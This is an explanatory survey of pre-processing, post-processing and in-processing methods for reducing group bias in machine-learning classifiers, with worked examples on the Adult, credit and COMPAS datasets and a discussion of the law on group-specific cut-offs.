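# Pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing methods for reducing bias in machine-learning classifiers

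## Repairing the training data, 2009 to 2013

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to categories, such as loan applicants to "approve" or "refuse". Engineers usually build one by giving a learning algorithm a table of past cases with known outcomes, called labels. The algorithm then searches for a rule that reproduces the labels from the other columns. If the labels record decisions that favoured men over women, a rule that reproduces them well will usually favour men too.

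Researchers who study bias in classifiers compare results across groups defined by a protected attribute, A, such as sex or race. The simplest criterion is demographic parity, also called statistical parity, which requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate, or P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ is the decision. The disparity is the gap between the two rates. A bank that approves 30% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants has a disparity of 10 percentage points. Demographic parity ignores whether decisions are correct, so a perfect predictor violates it if the actual outcome is more common in one group than the other. Equalized odds, a criterion from 2016, takes correctness into account by comparing error rates.

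*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) divides bias-reduction methods into three groups. Pre-processing alters the training data, in-processing alters the training procedure, and post-processing alters the outputs of a trained model. Pre-processing is practical because developers can train any standard learning algorithm on the repaired data.

### Why deleting the attribute fails

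The simplest repair is to delete the column that holds A. Kamiran and Calders (2011) began by testing this repair in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, which brought together the repairs they had been publishing since 2009. On each of four datasets, they trained a decision tree, a model that classifies by a sequence of simple tests on the columns, once with A and once without it.

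| Dataset | Disparity with A | Disparity without A |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09% | 9.32% |
| US census income (Adult) | 16.48% | 16.65% |
| US communities and crimes | 40.14% | 38.07% |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.91% | 17.92% |

Deleting the sex column halved the disparity on the Dutch data, to about 18 points. On the Adult dataset, 48,842 US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, it increased the disparity very slightly. Deletion failed there because the records also have a column for family relationship, whose values include "husband" and "wife", and this still reveals the sex of many people. Edwards and Storkey (2015) state the general problem in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, where they explain that information about A leaks back into the decisions whenever A depends statistically on the other columns.

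Kamiran and Calders used as their baseline a method that removes the columns most correlated with A, as well as A itself. This reduces disparity but also lowers accuracy, because the additional columns contain legitimate information too.

### Massaging, reweighing and resampling

Kamiran and Calders propose remedies that keep A available during training and change the data until A and the label are independent. In their running example, an employer hired four of the five male applicants and two of the five female applicants, a disparity of 40 percentage points.

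They call relabelling "massaging". A preliminary model ranks everybody by the estimated probability of a positive label. The procedure then relabels the highest-ranked rejected members of the disadvantaged group as positive and an equal number of the lowest-ranked accepted members of the other group as negative. It chooses these borderline cases because false labels there should reduce accuracy least. The number of pairs to change is the disparity times n₀ × n₁ / n, where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the groups and n is their sum. Here that is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1, so one rejected woman with a score of 40% becomes a hire, one hired man with a score of 69% becomes a rejection, and each group ends with three hires out of five.

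Rewriting people's records is intrusive, as Kamiran and Calders concede. Reweighing leaves the labels alone and gives each person a weight that depends only on group and label:

W(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a and Y = y)

The numerator is the share of the data that a group-and-label cell would hold if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually holds. Women are 50% of the applicants, and 60% of all applicants are hired, so under independence hired women would make up 30% of the data. They actually make up 20%, so their weight is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

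| Cell | People | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired women | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Hired men | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

Both groups now have a weighted total of 5, of which 3 is positive, so the weighted positive rate is 60% for women and for men. The rates would also match with other numbers, because multiplying a cell's observed share by its weight cancels the denominator and leaves P(A = a) × P(Y = y). The weighted positive rate in every group therefore equals the overall rate P(Y = 1). During training, an error on the rejected man counts twice as much as it would without the weights.

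For learning algorithms that cannot take weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the data, duplicating or dropping records in each cell until it reaches its expected size. Uniform sampling chooses the records at random. Preferential sampling chooses those closest to the decision boundary, on the theory that past bias most often changed the outcome in borderline cases.

### Test results and the price in accuracy

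For the tests, they split each dataset into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth in rotation, and repaired only the training parts. They paired five versions of the repairs with five standard classifiers. In the raw Adult labels, the disparity between men and women is 19.45 points. The most striking result on Adult came from preferential sampling with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each person according to the seven most similar people in the training data. Disparity fell from 17.93 points to 0.11, and the classifier had no access to sex when it made predictions. With a decision tree that did have access to sex at prediction time, preferential sampling cut disparity from 16.48 points to 3.32, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Predicting a low income for everybody would give about 76% accuracy on this dataset and no disparity. Massaging and preferential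 sampling generally gave the best combinations of accuracy and disparity. Reweighing and uniform sampling did somewhat worse, though reweighing kept accuracy high.

Some loss of accuracy follows from arithmetic. Suppose a classifier reproduces every label in a dataset of size n. Changing one decision in a group of size n₀ then lowers accuracy by 1/n and moves that group's positive rate by 1/n₀. Accuracy falls least when the changes are made in the smaller group, and the loss is that group's share of the data times the disparity removed. If the total number of positive decisions has to stay fixed, every change in one group needs an opposite change in the other group, of size n₁, and the loss becomes 2 × (n₀/n) × (n₁/n) times the disparity removed. In both cases accuracy falls linearly as the disparity is removed. Women make up 33% of Adult, so removing the full 19.45-point disparity from a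 perfect classifier would lower accuracy by about 6.4 points, or 8.6 with the total fixed.

Imperfect classifiers lose less accuracy than perfect ones when their decisions are changed to reduce disparity, since a changed decision sometimes corrects a mistake. Kamiran and Calders prove that random changes to a classifier of accuracy acc lower its accuracy by only (2 × acc − 1) times as much, and their experiments show that changing the least certain decisions lowers it even less. The decision tree above lost 1.75 points of accuracy while reducing disparity by 13.16 points, whereas random changes would have lowered accuracy by at least 3.1 points for the same reduction.

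"Accuracy" here means agreement with the recorded labels, which past bias may have distorted. Kamiran and Calders accept this openly, because any other measure would require guessing which labels are wrong. They also assume that the classifier should make about as many positive decisions as the data contain, since a bank has only so much money to lend, and that it should not use A at decision time. A firm may have to defend doing so in court, and they find it contradictory to consult an attribute to ensure that decisions do not depend on it. This last assumption rules out separate cut-offs for each group, the best solution under their own theory.

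### Why clean data can still give unequal decisions

Kamiran and Calders claim only that a classifier trained on repaired data is "likely" to discriminate less. The example of the ten applicants shows why they could not claim more. A classifier that uses only the job type (board, healthcare or education) and picks the label with the larger weighted count would accept board and healthcare applicants and reject education applicants. This is because all four board applicants succeeded, all three education applicants failed, and the weighted count for healthcare applicants is 2.25 for hiring and 2 against. Every man applied for a board or healthcare job, while three of the five women applied for education jobs, so the classifier accepts 100% of the men and 40% of the women. That is a disparity of 60 percentage points, although the weighted training data had none. The weights balance the training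 data, but they don't change the features of the people the classifier later judges.

How much of the repair carries over to the classifier also depends on the learning algorithm. Kamiran and Calders applied a nearest-neighbour classifier to massaged data and varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 19. Disparity and accuracy both rose as neighbours were added. The changed labels tend to have less effect on an algorithm that averages over many records than on one that is sensitive to single records.

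### Learned fair representations

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, tested massaging with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and found that it performed well on Adult but had trouble keeping disparity low on a larger set of hospital data. Their own method replaces each record with a new description, or representation, that keeps the useful information and hides the group. It suits an arrangement in which an impartial party, perhaps a regulator, holds the raw data, including A, and gives vendors only the representations. The vendors can then build whatever classifiers they like. If the representations truly contain no information about the group, no vendor can discriminate by it, whether deliberately or through carelessness.

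The representation uses a set of K prototypes, points v₁ to v_K in the same space as the records, which one can picture as typical people. Each person belongs to all of them in different shares. Person n's share in prototype k is

M(n, k) = exp(−d(xₙ, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(xₙ, vⱼ))

where xₙ is the person's record and d is a weighted squared distance. Near prototypes get large shares, and a person's shares add up to 1. Training places the prototypes so as to minimise a weighted sum of three losses. The parity loss adds up, over all prototypes, the absolute difference between the two groups' average shares. The reconstruction loss is the squared error that results from rebuilding each record as a mixture of prototypes in proportion to its shares; it keeps the representation informative. The prediction loss measures how badly the representation predicts the label, where the predicted score is ŷₙ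 = Σₖ M(n, k) × wₖ and each wₖ is a number between 0 and 1 that training attaches to prototype k.

Parity over prototypes carries over to the average scores because this last step is linear. A group's average score is the sum, over prototypes, of wₖ times the group's average share in prototype k. If the average shares match, the average scores match, whatever the values of wₖ. If the shares match only roughly, the gap in average scores is at most half the parity loss. This guarantee covers only averages. If everybody in one group scores 0.6, while the other group divides evenly between 0.9 and 0.3, both groups average 0.6, but a cut-off at 0.5 accepts all of the first group and half of the second. Exact parity carries over to decisions only if the vendor draws them at random with probability ŷₙ.

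Zemel and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. German credit covers 1,000 bank customers, with age as the protected attribute A. Their version of Adult has 45,222 records, with sex as A. Heritage Health covers 147,473 patients, with A recording whether they are over or under 65, and the task is to predict whether a patient will spend any days in hospital that year. They compared the method with massaging, plain logistic regression and logistic regression with a fairness penalty. Their method reached very low disparity on all three datasets and kept fairly high accuracy. On the Adult test data, the average shares of any prototype for men and women differed by at most 0.0027.

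They also tested whether a representation prepared for one task would work for another. They removed age from the Adult records, trained the representation to predict income with sex as A, and then trained a linear model to predict age from the shares. Compared with a linear model on the raw records, accuracy dropped by less than 7% and disparity by more than 97%. This test covered only one extra task on one dataset. In a later test, in *Fair Representation* (2021), the same method made predictions only slightly fairer on tasks unknown in advance. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also reports that a newer method dominates it on US census income data.

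The conversion itself uses A, because the weights in the distance d differ between the groups. Zemel and colleagues defend the different weights with the example of two communities, one where high grades in economics predict success at university and one where excellence in sport does. The impartial party therefore needs A for every new person, although the vendor never handles it.

### Leakage from the representation

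The two-party arrangement works only as well as A is concealed. Zemel and colleagues tested this by training a predictor of A on the shares, and its accuracy moved well towards the 50% of random guessing on all three datasets. But the predictor was linear, and the parity loss already works to make linear predictors fail, so the test came close to repeating the training objective. He, Li and colleagues (2026) set out the general result in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. When the groups have equal averages on every coordinate, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, but a nonlinear one may still recover the attribute.

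Two groups can have the same average shares even when individual shares reveal who belongs to which group. Suppose there are two prototypes, every woman has shares of 0.5 and 0.5, half of the men have shares of 1 and 0, and the other half have 0 and 1. The averages match exactly and the parity loss is zero, yet equal shares identify every woman. Zemel and colleagues concluded from the figure of 0.0027 that the representation holds almost no information about A. This is right for a single prototype drawn at random according to a person's shares, but in their transfer test the later model received the shares themselves, which can reveal far more.

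Stronger predictors did find the attribute, A. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, which Zemel co-wrote, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) recovered it from the 2013 method's representation with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) used an automated search to choose the best attacking model for eight methods on six datasets. The chosen models predicted A well above chance at many or all settings of learned fair representations, as implemented in the software library AIF360, and of other deterministic methods. Methods that add randomness or round coarsely did hide A at strong settings. Cerrato and colleagues' explanation is that a deterministic mapping that sends different people to different representations is in principle reversible, so it cannot destroy information about A.

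Edwards and Storkey trained a representation against an adversary, a second neural network that tries to predict A from the representation while the first learns to prevent this. This training may protect only against the adversaries it used. Balunović and colleagues attacked three later methods of this type on the Adult dataset, using larger networks than the original adversaries or adding simple preprocessing. The accuracy of recovering A rose from 50.00% to 85.18% for one method, from 72.05% to 84.58% for another and from 66.68% to 74.50% for the third. For their own method, they computed an upper bound of 61.12% on the accuracy of any predictor, which holds if the distribution of the input data has been estimated well. The attack they tried reached 59.56%.

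Leakage does not make a method's own decisions unequal, and Cerrato and colleagues found fairly equal decisions from several methods whose representations leaked. But the regulator cannot safely give such data to a vendor that is free to use any model.

### Reweighing tested again in 2025

Reweighing is a much simpler idea and is still widely used. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, tested whether the 2009 formula gives good weights. They trained random forests on 11 datasets with equal weights, with the formula's weights, and with weights from a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates candidate weights and keeps the best. Both the formula and the genetic algorithm assigned one weight to each combination of group and label. For each approach, the team trained 1,000 models on each of 20 splits of the data and assessed the range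 of trade-offs between predictive performance and fairness that the best models offered.

The formula's weights did not perform significantly differently from equal weights, either on demographic parity or on gaps in the false negative rate, the share of actual positives that a classifier rejects. Evolved weights beat both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets when the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only 2 when the goals were accuracy and equal false negative rates. The measure favors a search over many weights, because it rewards a wide spread of trade-offs, which a single fixed set of weights cannot produce. The result is therefore weak evidence that the formula fails to reduce disparity, and it covers only one learning algorithm. It is stronger evidence that evolved weights are a better choice than the formula for a developer who wants demographic parity and can do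 a thousand training runs.

Saini and colleagues suspect that demographic parity is also an easy target to meet, and they give a toy example with six people. A classifier first accepts neither of the two people in one group and three of the four in the other. After reweighing, it accepts one of the four and still neither of the two. Disparity falls from 75 to 25 percentage points and accuracy stays at four out of six, but no one new is accepted and one qualified person is now rejected.

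## Adjusting the decisions of a finished model, from 2016

Kamiran and Calders had decided against separate cut-offs for each group because applying them requires the protected attribute, A, for every decision. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, accepted that requirement and built a post-processing method on group-specific cut-offs. The method does not change the trained model. To set it up, a developer needs only the model's score, the group and the actual outcome for a sample of people, so it works even on a proprietary model that the developer cannot retrain. Hardt and colleagues also changed the goal from equal acceptance rates to equal error rates.

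### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

They had two objections to demographic parity, both of which Dwork and colleagues had raised in 2012. First, a bank can satisfy it by accepting creditworthy applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. This can happen without bad intent if the bank has little data on one group. Second, demographic parity can make predictions less accurate, since it can rule out even a perfect predictor.

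Equalized odds requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1

where Y is the actual outcome. With y = 1 this equalises the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive. With y = 0 it equalises the false positive rate, the share of actual negatives that it labels positive. Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for y = 1. In lending, it gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan in every group and requires nothing for people who would default. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria.

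Equal error rates generally conflict with calibration within groups, which requires a given score or decision to correspond to the same share of actual positives in every group. The share of accepted people who are actual positives is π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and π is the proportion of actual positives in the group. Groups with equal rates but different π therefore get different shares unless the classifier makes no false positives. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) credits the classic proofs of this conflict to Chouldechova and to Kleinberg and colleagues.

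Hardt and colleagues also use two hypothetical cases to prove a limit of their own criteria. In the first, the best score adds a bonus or penalty for group membership to a feature that reflects only the outcome, which looks like profiling. In the second, the best score is a person's wealth, which determines the chance of repayment and happens to differ between groups. Scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both cases, so any test that uses only those three quantities must pass both scores or fail both, and equalized odds fails both. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend the criteria as a way to find problems to investigate, and say that meeting them does not prove a system fair.

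### Choosing cut-offs and tossing coins

The method is easiest to follow on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Each cut-off gives a group one point on the graph, and the points for all cut-offs form the group's ROC curve. Lowering the cut-off accepts more people, which raises both rates and moves the point along the curve from (0, 0), where the classifier rejects everybody, towards (1, 1), where it accepts everybody. A more accurate score has a curve closer to the top left corner.

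Equal opportunity requires the groups to have the same true positive rate, which is the height of a point on the ROC curve. If the curves are continuous, each group has a cut-off that achieves any given rate, so two groups need only one fixed cut-off each. The developer searches over true positive rates for the pair of cut-offs with the lowest expected loss.

Equalized odds requires the groups to be at the same point, and their curves may meet only at the two useless corners. Hardt and colleagues get round this with a randomized classifier. If a classifier uses one cut-off with probability p and another otherwise, its rates lie on the straight line between the two corresponding points. It accepts everybody above the higher cut-off, rejects everybody below the lower one and tosses a weighted coin for people in between. Such mixtures let each group reach any point between the diagonal and its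 curve, with any dents in the curve filled in by straight lines. The developer picks the best point that all groups can reach. At each false positive rate, the group with the lowest curve limits the true positive rate for everybody. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) confirms that post-processing can always achieve equalized odds in binary classification, though the common point may be a poor one.

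The method also works when only yes-or-no decisions are available. Each group then has one point, and randomly changing some decisions can move it anywhere in the four-sided area whose corners are the original point, the point produced by flipping every decision, (0, 0) and (1, 1). For each of the two groups, the developer chooses the probability of a final "yes" after an original "yes" and after an original "no". Finding the best four probabilities is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

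### A worked example on Adult

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) reports the test results of a plain logistic regression on the Adult dataset as a baseline for its in-processing method. A positive decision is a prediction that the person earns more than $50,000.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| High earners labelled positive | 325 | 2,062 |
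| High earners labelled negative | 265 | 1,194 |
| Others labelled positive | 120 | 697 |
| Others labelled negative | 4,711 | 6,907 |
| False positive rate | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| True positive rate | 0.551 | 0.633 |

What follows is a calculation from these counts. Withdrawing a random share w of the men's positive decisions multiplies both of their rates by 1 − w. Granting a random share g of the women's negative decisions raises each of their rates by g times its distance from 1. The groups meet when

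0.0917 × (1 − w) = 0.0248 + g × (1 − 0.0248)

0.6333 × (1 − w) = 0.5508 + g × (1 − 0.5508)

The solution is w = 8.7% and g = 6.0%, which gives both groups a false positive rate of 0.084 and a true positive rate of 0.578. This is the most accurate pair of rates that both groups can share given these decisions. On average, about 241 men lose a positive decision, of whom 180 are high earners, and about 300 women gain one, of whom 16 are high earners. Accuracy falls from 86.0% to 83.6% overall, from 92.9% to 88.0% for women, and from 82.6% to 81.5% for men.

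The results also show the conflict with calibration. Before the adjustment, 73% of positive decisions for women and 75% of those for men were correct. Afterwards, the figures were 46% and 75%.

A developer with the full scores can do better than accepting rejected women at random. Only 5% of the women whom the model rejected are high earners, so random acceptance mostly adds mistakes. Lowering the women's cut-off would instead accept those just below the current one, whose chances of being high earners are close to even. The women's true positive rate is also uncertain, because it comes from 590 people and has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues point out in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) that rates that match exactly in a sample will almost certainly differ in the population.

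### What each rule costs a lender

Hardt and colleagues tried the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race (Asian, white, Hispanic or black) as A. They defined a defaulter as anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which means it loses about 4.6 times as much on a loan to a defaulter as it gains on a loan to a non-defaulter.

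| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% |
| One cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for everybody, black non-defaulters were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian non-defaulters. Demographic parity reversed the pattern. Equal opportunity removed the gap and cost the lender less than a quarter of what demographic parity did. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the scores predict default best for white people, and under equalized odds the lender may not use that extra accuracy. It also made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group.

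Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this cost. Under a single cut-off, a lender has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group that it classifies badly, because the group's members bear the consequences. Requiring equal error rates shifts the cost to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better data. The profit figures illustrate how the rules rank but do not predict a real bank's profits, because the study measured default on any account. The risk of default on a single new loan at the same score was only about 2%.

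### When post-processing is close to optimal

Post-processing a good enough score gives nearly the best possible result, according to a theorem in the 2016 paper. Let R* be the ideal score, the true probability of a positive outcome given everything known about the person, including A. Hardt and colleagues first prove that some combination of R* and A yields the most accurate of all classifiers that satisfy equalized odds. For an imperfect score R, they define a distance d between R and R*. For each cut-off, group and outcome, it compares the share of people whose score exceeds the cut-off under R with the share under R*, and d is the largest difference. The best equalized-odds classifier built from R then satisfies

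expected loss ≤ lowest possible expected loss under equalized odds + 2√2 × d

If d is 0.01 and the loss is the error rate, post-processing loses at most 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. The same bound holds for equal opportunity. The theorem assumes a bounded loss, exact knowledge of how scores, groups and outcomes are distributed, and access to A at decision time. The bound is relative only to other classifiers that meet the criterion, so the increase in loss over the original model can still be large.

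Woodworth and colleagues showed that post-processing can lose much accuracy when the score is not close to R*. In their example, half of all people are positive, and the data contain one feature besides A. In one version, A matches the outcome 95% of the time and the feature matches it 90% of the time. A classifier trained to minimise errors predicts from A alone. Post-processing then has only A to work with and can equalise the rates only by ignoring it, which gives 50% accuracy. A classifier that used the feature alone would satisfy equalized odds with 90% accuracy.

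This does not contradict the theorem, because a yes-or-no prediction is far from the true probability, and the true probability would have preserved the information in the feature. Training on squared error, which rewards accurate probabilities, solves the problem if the model can take any form. If the model may use only one column, this approach also fails, because training still selects A. The restriction matters in practice because developers with limited data have to limit their models somehow. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the criterion during training and then use post-processing to remove any remaining disparity.

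### Levelling down

The Adult example is more troubling when the goal is equal opportunity. With only yes-or-no decisions to adjust, the most accurate solution withdraws 13% of the men's positive decisions at random and leaves the women's decisions unchanged. About 268 high-earning men lose a correct decision, and no woman benefits. Raising the women's true positive rate to the men's original rate instead would require changing 18% of the women's negative decisions to positive.

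| Adjustment | Women's true positive rate | Men's true positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 63.3% | 86.0% |
| Equalized odds | 57.8% | 57.8% | 83.6% |
| Equal opportunity, most accurate | 55.1% | 55.1% | 84.9% |
| Equal opportunity, men's rate kept | 63.3% | 63.3% | 81.0% |

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object that fairness methods often equalise groups by making results worse for one without improving them for another, which they call levelling down. They argue that researchers do not make the measurements needed to justify it. The objection is strongest in settings such as cancer screening, where equalising true positive rates can mean missing more cancers in one group without finding more in another. They propose setting minimum rates instead, such as a true positive rate of at least 60% for every group, so that no group's rate has to be lowered to match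 another's.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, answer that requiring equal error rates need not express a belief that equality is good in itself. Every real system makes mistakes, and someone who does not value equality for its own sake might still use these criteria to check whether the mistakes fall more heavily on one group. Hertweck and colleagues accept that enforcing equality still risks the harm of levelling down. They regard a minimum rate as a reasonable alternative for people who care more about preventing severe harm to any group than about equal treatment. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) rules out levelling down by combining equality with a baseline below which no group's results may fall.

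Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, including Mittelstadt and Russell, prove in *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) that equality and levelling up coincide when places are limited. Suppose that a university has 1,000 places and wants to reduce the harm to the worst-off group, where a group's harm falls as it receives more places. Moving a place to that group improves the result as long as it is worse off than another, so the process stops only when the groups are equal. Taking places from an advantaged group is then unavoidable, and levelling down means leaving places empty. By that standard, the 13% withdrawal on Adult is clearly levelling down, since it removes about 359 positive decisions without giving them to anyone else. Levelling down is even harder to justify in a screening programme that can expand.

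### Separate cut-offs and the law

Kamiran and Calders worried that a firm might have to defend group-specific cut-offs in court, and in the United States the worry is well founded. American law prohibits disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring model that scores applicants would plausibly count as such a test, and Hardt and colleagues' method does almost exactly what the Act prohibits. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race or sex, and its regulations generally bar lenders from asking about either, except for mortgages.

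A separate doctrine, disparate impact, covers neutral practices that have unequal effects, which gives firms a reason to reduce disparities. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give enforcement of this doctrine low priority. The order weakened the pressure on firms to correct their models but left the prohibition on disparate treatment in place.

One response is to use A during training and hide it at decision time. Lipton and colleagues (2018) replied that this can also treat people unequally, through proxies. In their example, an employer hires on work experience, and the data include hair length and show that women have less experience than men. A classifier that must equalise hiring rates without using sex as an input learns to reward long hair, so it favours long-haired men and penalises short-haired women, although hair length is irrelevant to the job. Separate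 cut-offs for men and women would have kept the ranking by experience within each sex.

Later research gives good reasons not to regard methods that lack access to the protected attribute, A, as neutral. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) proves that the best classifier that satisfies demographic parity without access to A relies on the probability that a person belongs to each group, inferred from the other columns. When the classifier has access to A, the best solution preserves the order of people within each group. Hiding A also tends to make the correction less effective. In the experiments of *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), the versions with access to A usually reached lower disparity, because inferred group membership is less reliable than the recorded attribute. These findings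 do not make separate cut-offs for each group lawful, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits them regardless of what the alternative does.

European law may also prevent a developer from holding the data at all. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health, though not sex or age. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. They must secure the data, keep it from third parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems. Group-specific cut-offs fit the exception poorly because they require the ethnicity of every new applicant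 for as long as the system runs, whereas a developer measuring a disparity or reweighing a training set needs ethnicity only once. EU equality law also prohibits direct discrimination, with limited room for positive action.

### Several criteria at once

Where the law permits the use of A, a developer may want to meet more than one criterion. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) extends the geometry of 2016 to do this. Jiang and Dobriban first choose the true and false positive rates that each group should have, then build a classifier that produces them. Acceptance rates, error rates and accuracy are all weighted sums of those two rates, so a linear program can handle them together. Predictive parity, which requires positive decisions to be correct equally often in every group, is harder because it involves a ratio. Jiang and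 Dobriban fix a target value for the ratio and require every group to be close to it, which makes the condition linear. They solve the program for a grid of target values and keep the best answer.

To reach the chosen rates, Jiang and Dobriban combine group-specific cut-offs with random changes to the resulting decisions. Hardt and colleagues had used the two techniques separately, which limits the rates a classifier can reach. Many combinations produce the same rates, and Jiang and Dobriban select the one with the fewest random changes.

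They tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among American defendants, and on ACSIncome, a larger set of census records with five groups. They asked for gaps of at most 5 percentage points on four criteria at once and averaged the results over 50 runs.

| | COMPAS before | COMPAS after | ACSIncome before | ACSIncome after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 61% | 79% | 69% |
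| Gap in acceptance rate | 28 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Gap in true positive rate | 27 | 3 | 24 | 5 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 19 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Gap in predictive parity | 7 | 7 | 23 | 7 |

Predictive parity missed the target slightly on both datasets. The random step changed about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on ACSIncome, on top of the changes from the new cut-offs. An idealised version with access to the test data reached only 62% accuracy on COMPAS and 69% on ACSIncome, so most of the loss in accuracy comes from the criteria themselves. A competing method that enforced demographic parity alone kept 78% accuracy on ACSIncome but widened the gap in predictive parity from 23 points to 35.

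Jiang and Dobriban's own method had a similar side effect on a criterion outside the four, the false omission rate, which is the share of rejected people who are actual positives. On ACSIncome, the gap between groups in this rate rose from 8 points to 23. When they constrained this gap as well as predictive parity and equal opportunity, they had to relax the limit to 10 points and drop the other two criteria. Accuracy fell to 57%, and the gap in false positive rates grew from 9 points to 57.

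## Building the constraint into training, 2018

Group-specific cut-offs require the protected attribute, A, for every decision, and they cannot recover information that training discarded. In-processing can avoid both problems by making the criterion part of training. Researchers had already tried this, but Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* that the existing methods worked only with particular families of classifiers, such as support vector machines. Many also enforced a weaker condition than the criterion itself, such as a lack of correlation with A.

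Two methods published in 2018 are much less restrictive. Adversarial debiasing works with any model that learns by gradient descent, and the reductions method works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples.

### A second model that guesses the group

Zhang and colleagues train two models at once. The predictor estimates the outcome, Y, from a person's record. The adversary receives the predictor's score and estimates the person's group, A. If the score helps the adversary, it carries information about the group, and training adjusts the predictor to remove that information. Edwards and Storkey's earlier adversary received an internal representation, whereas this one receives only the final output.

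The developer chooses the criterion by choosing what the adversary receives.

| Criterion | Adversary's input | Adversary's training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Score | Everybody |
| Equalized odds | Score and actual outcome | Everybody |
| Equal opportunity | Score | Actual positives only |

In the second row, the adversary can already predict A to some extent from the outcome, because high earners are more often men. The predictor can only remove the information about A in its score that goes beyond what the outcome provides, which is exactly what equalized odds requires.

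Gradient descent works by computing the gradient of a loss, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and then stepping the opposite way. The adversary learns in this ordinary manner. The predictor steps against a sum of three terms:

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α × ∇L_A

Here L_P and L_A are the losses of the predictor and the adversary, both gradients are taken with respect to the predictor's weights, and α sets the strength of the correction. The first term is the ordinary training gradient. The second, the projection, removes the part of the first term that lies along the adversary's gradient, because a step that improves the predictions might otherwise make A easier to guess. The third term changes the weights in the direction that raises the adversary's loss.

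Suppose that the predictor has two weights, ∇L_P is (3, 4), ∇L_A is (1, 0) and α is 1. Without the projection, the sum is (2, 4) and the predictor moves by (−2, −4), measured in multiples of a small step size. In the same units, the adversary's loss falls by 2, so the step helps the adversary despite the third term. Subtracting the projection, (3, 0), changes the move to (1, −4). The adversary's loss now rises by 1, while the predictor's loss still falls, by 13 instead of 22. The third term is still needed because training estimates gradients from small batches of data, and random errors in those estimates would otherwise let information about A back into the predictor.

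In a simulation in the same paper, one feature, u, was on average one unit higher in group 1 than in group 0. Plain logistic regression based its score on 0.7u + 0.7A. Training for demographic parity changed this to 0.6u − 0.6A + 0.6, which subtracts the average advantage of group 1. The predictor could do this only because A was among its inputs, as sex was in the test on Adult. The method also works without A as an input, but the version Zhang and colleagues tested would face the same legal objection as separate cut-offs.

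### Results on Adult

For the Adult dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression with and without an adversary for equalized odds.

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| Missed high earners | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| False positive rate | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.070 |
| False negative rate | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.367 | 0.435 |

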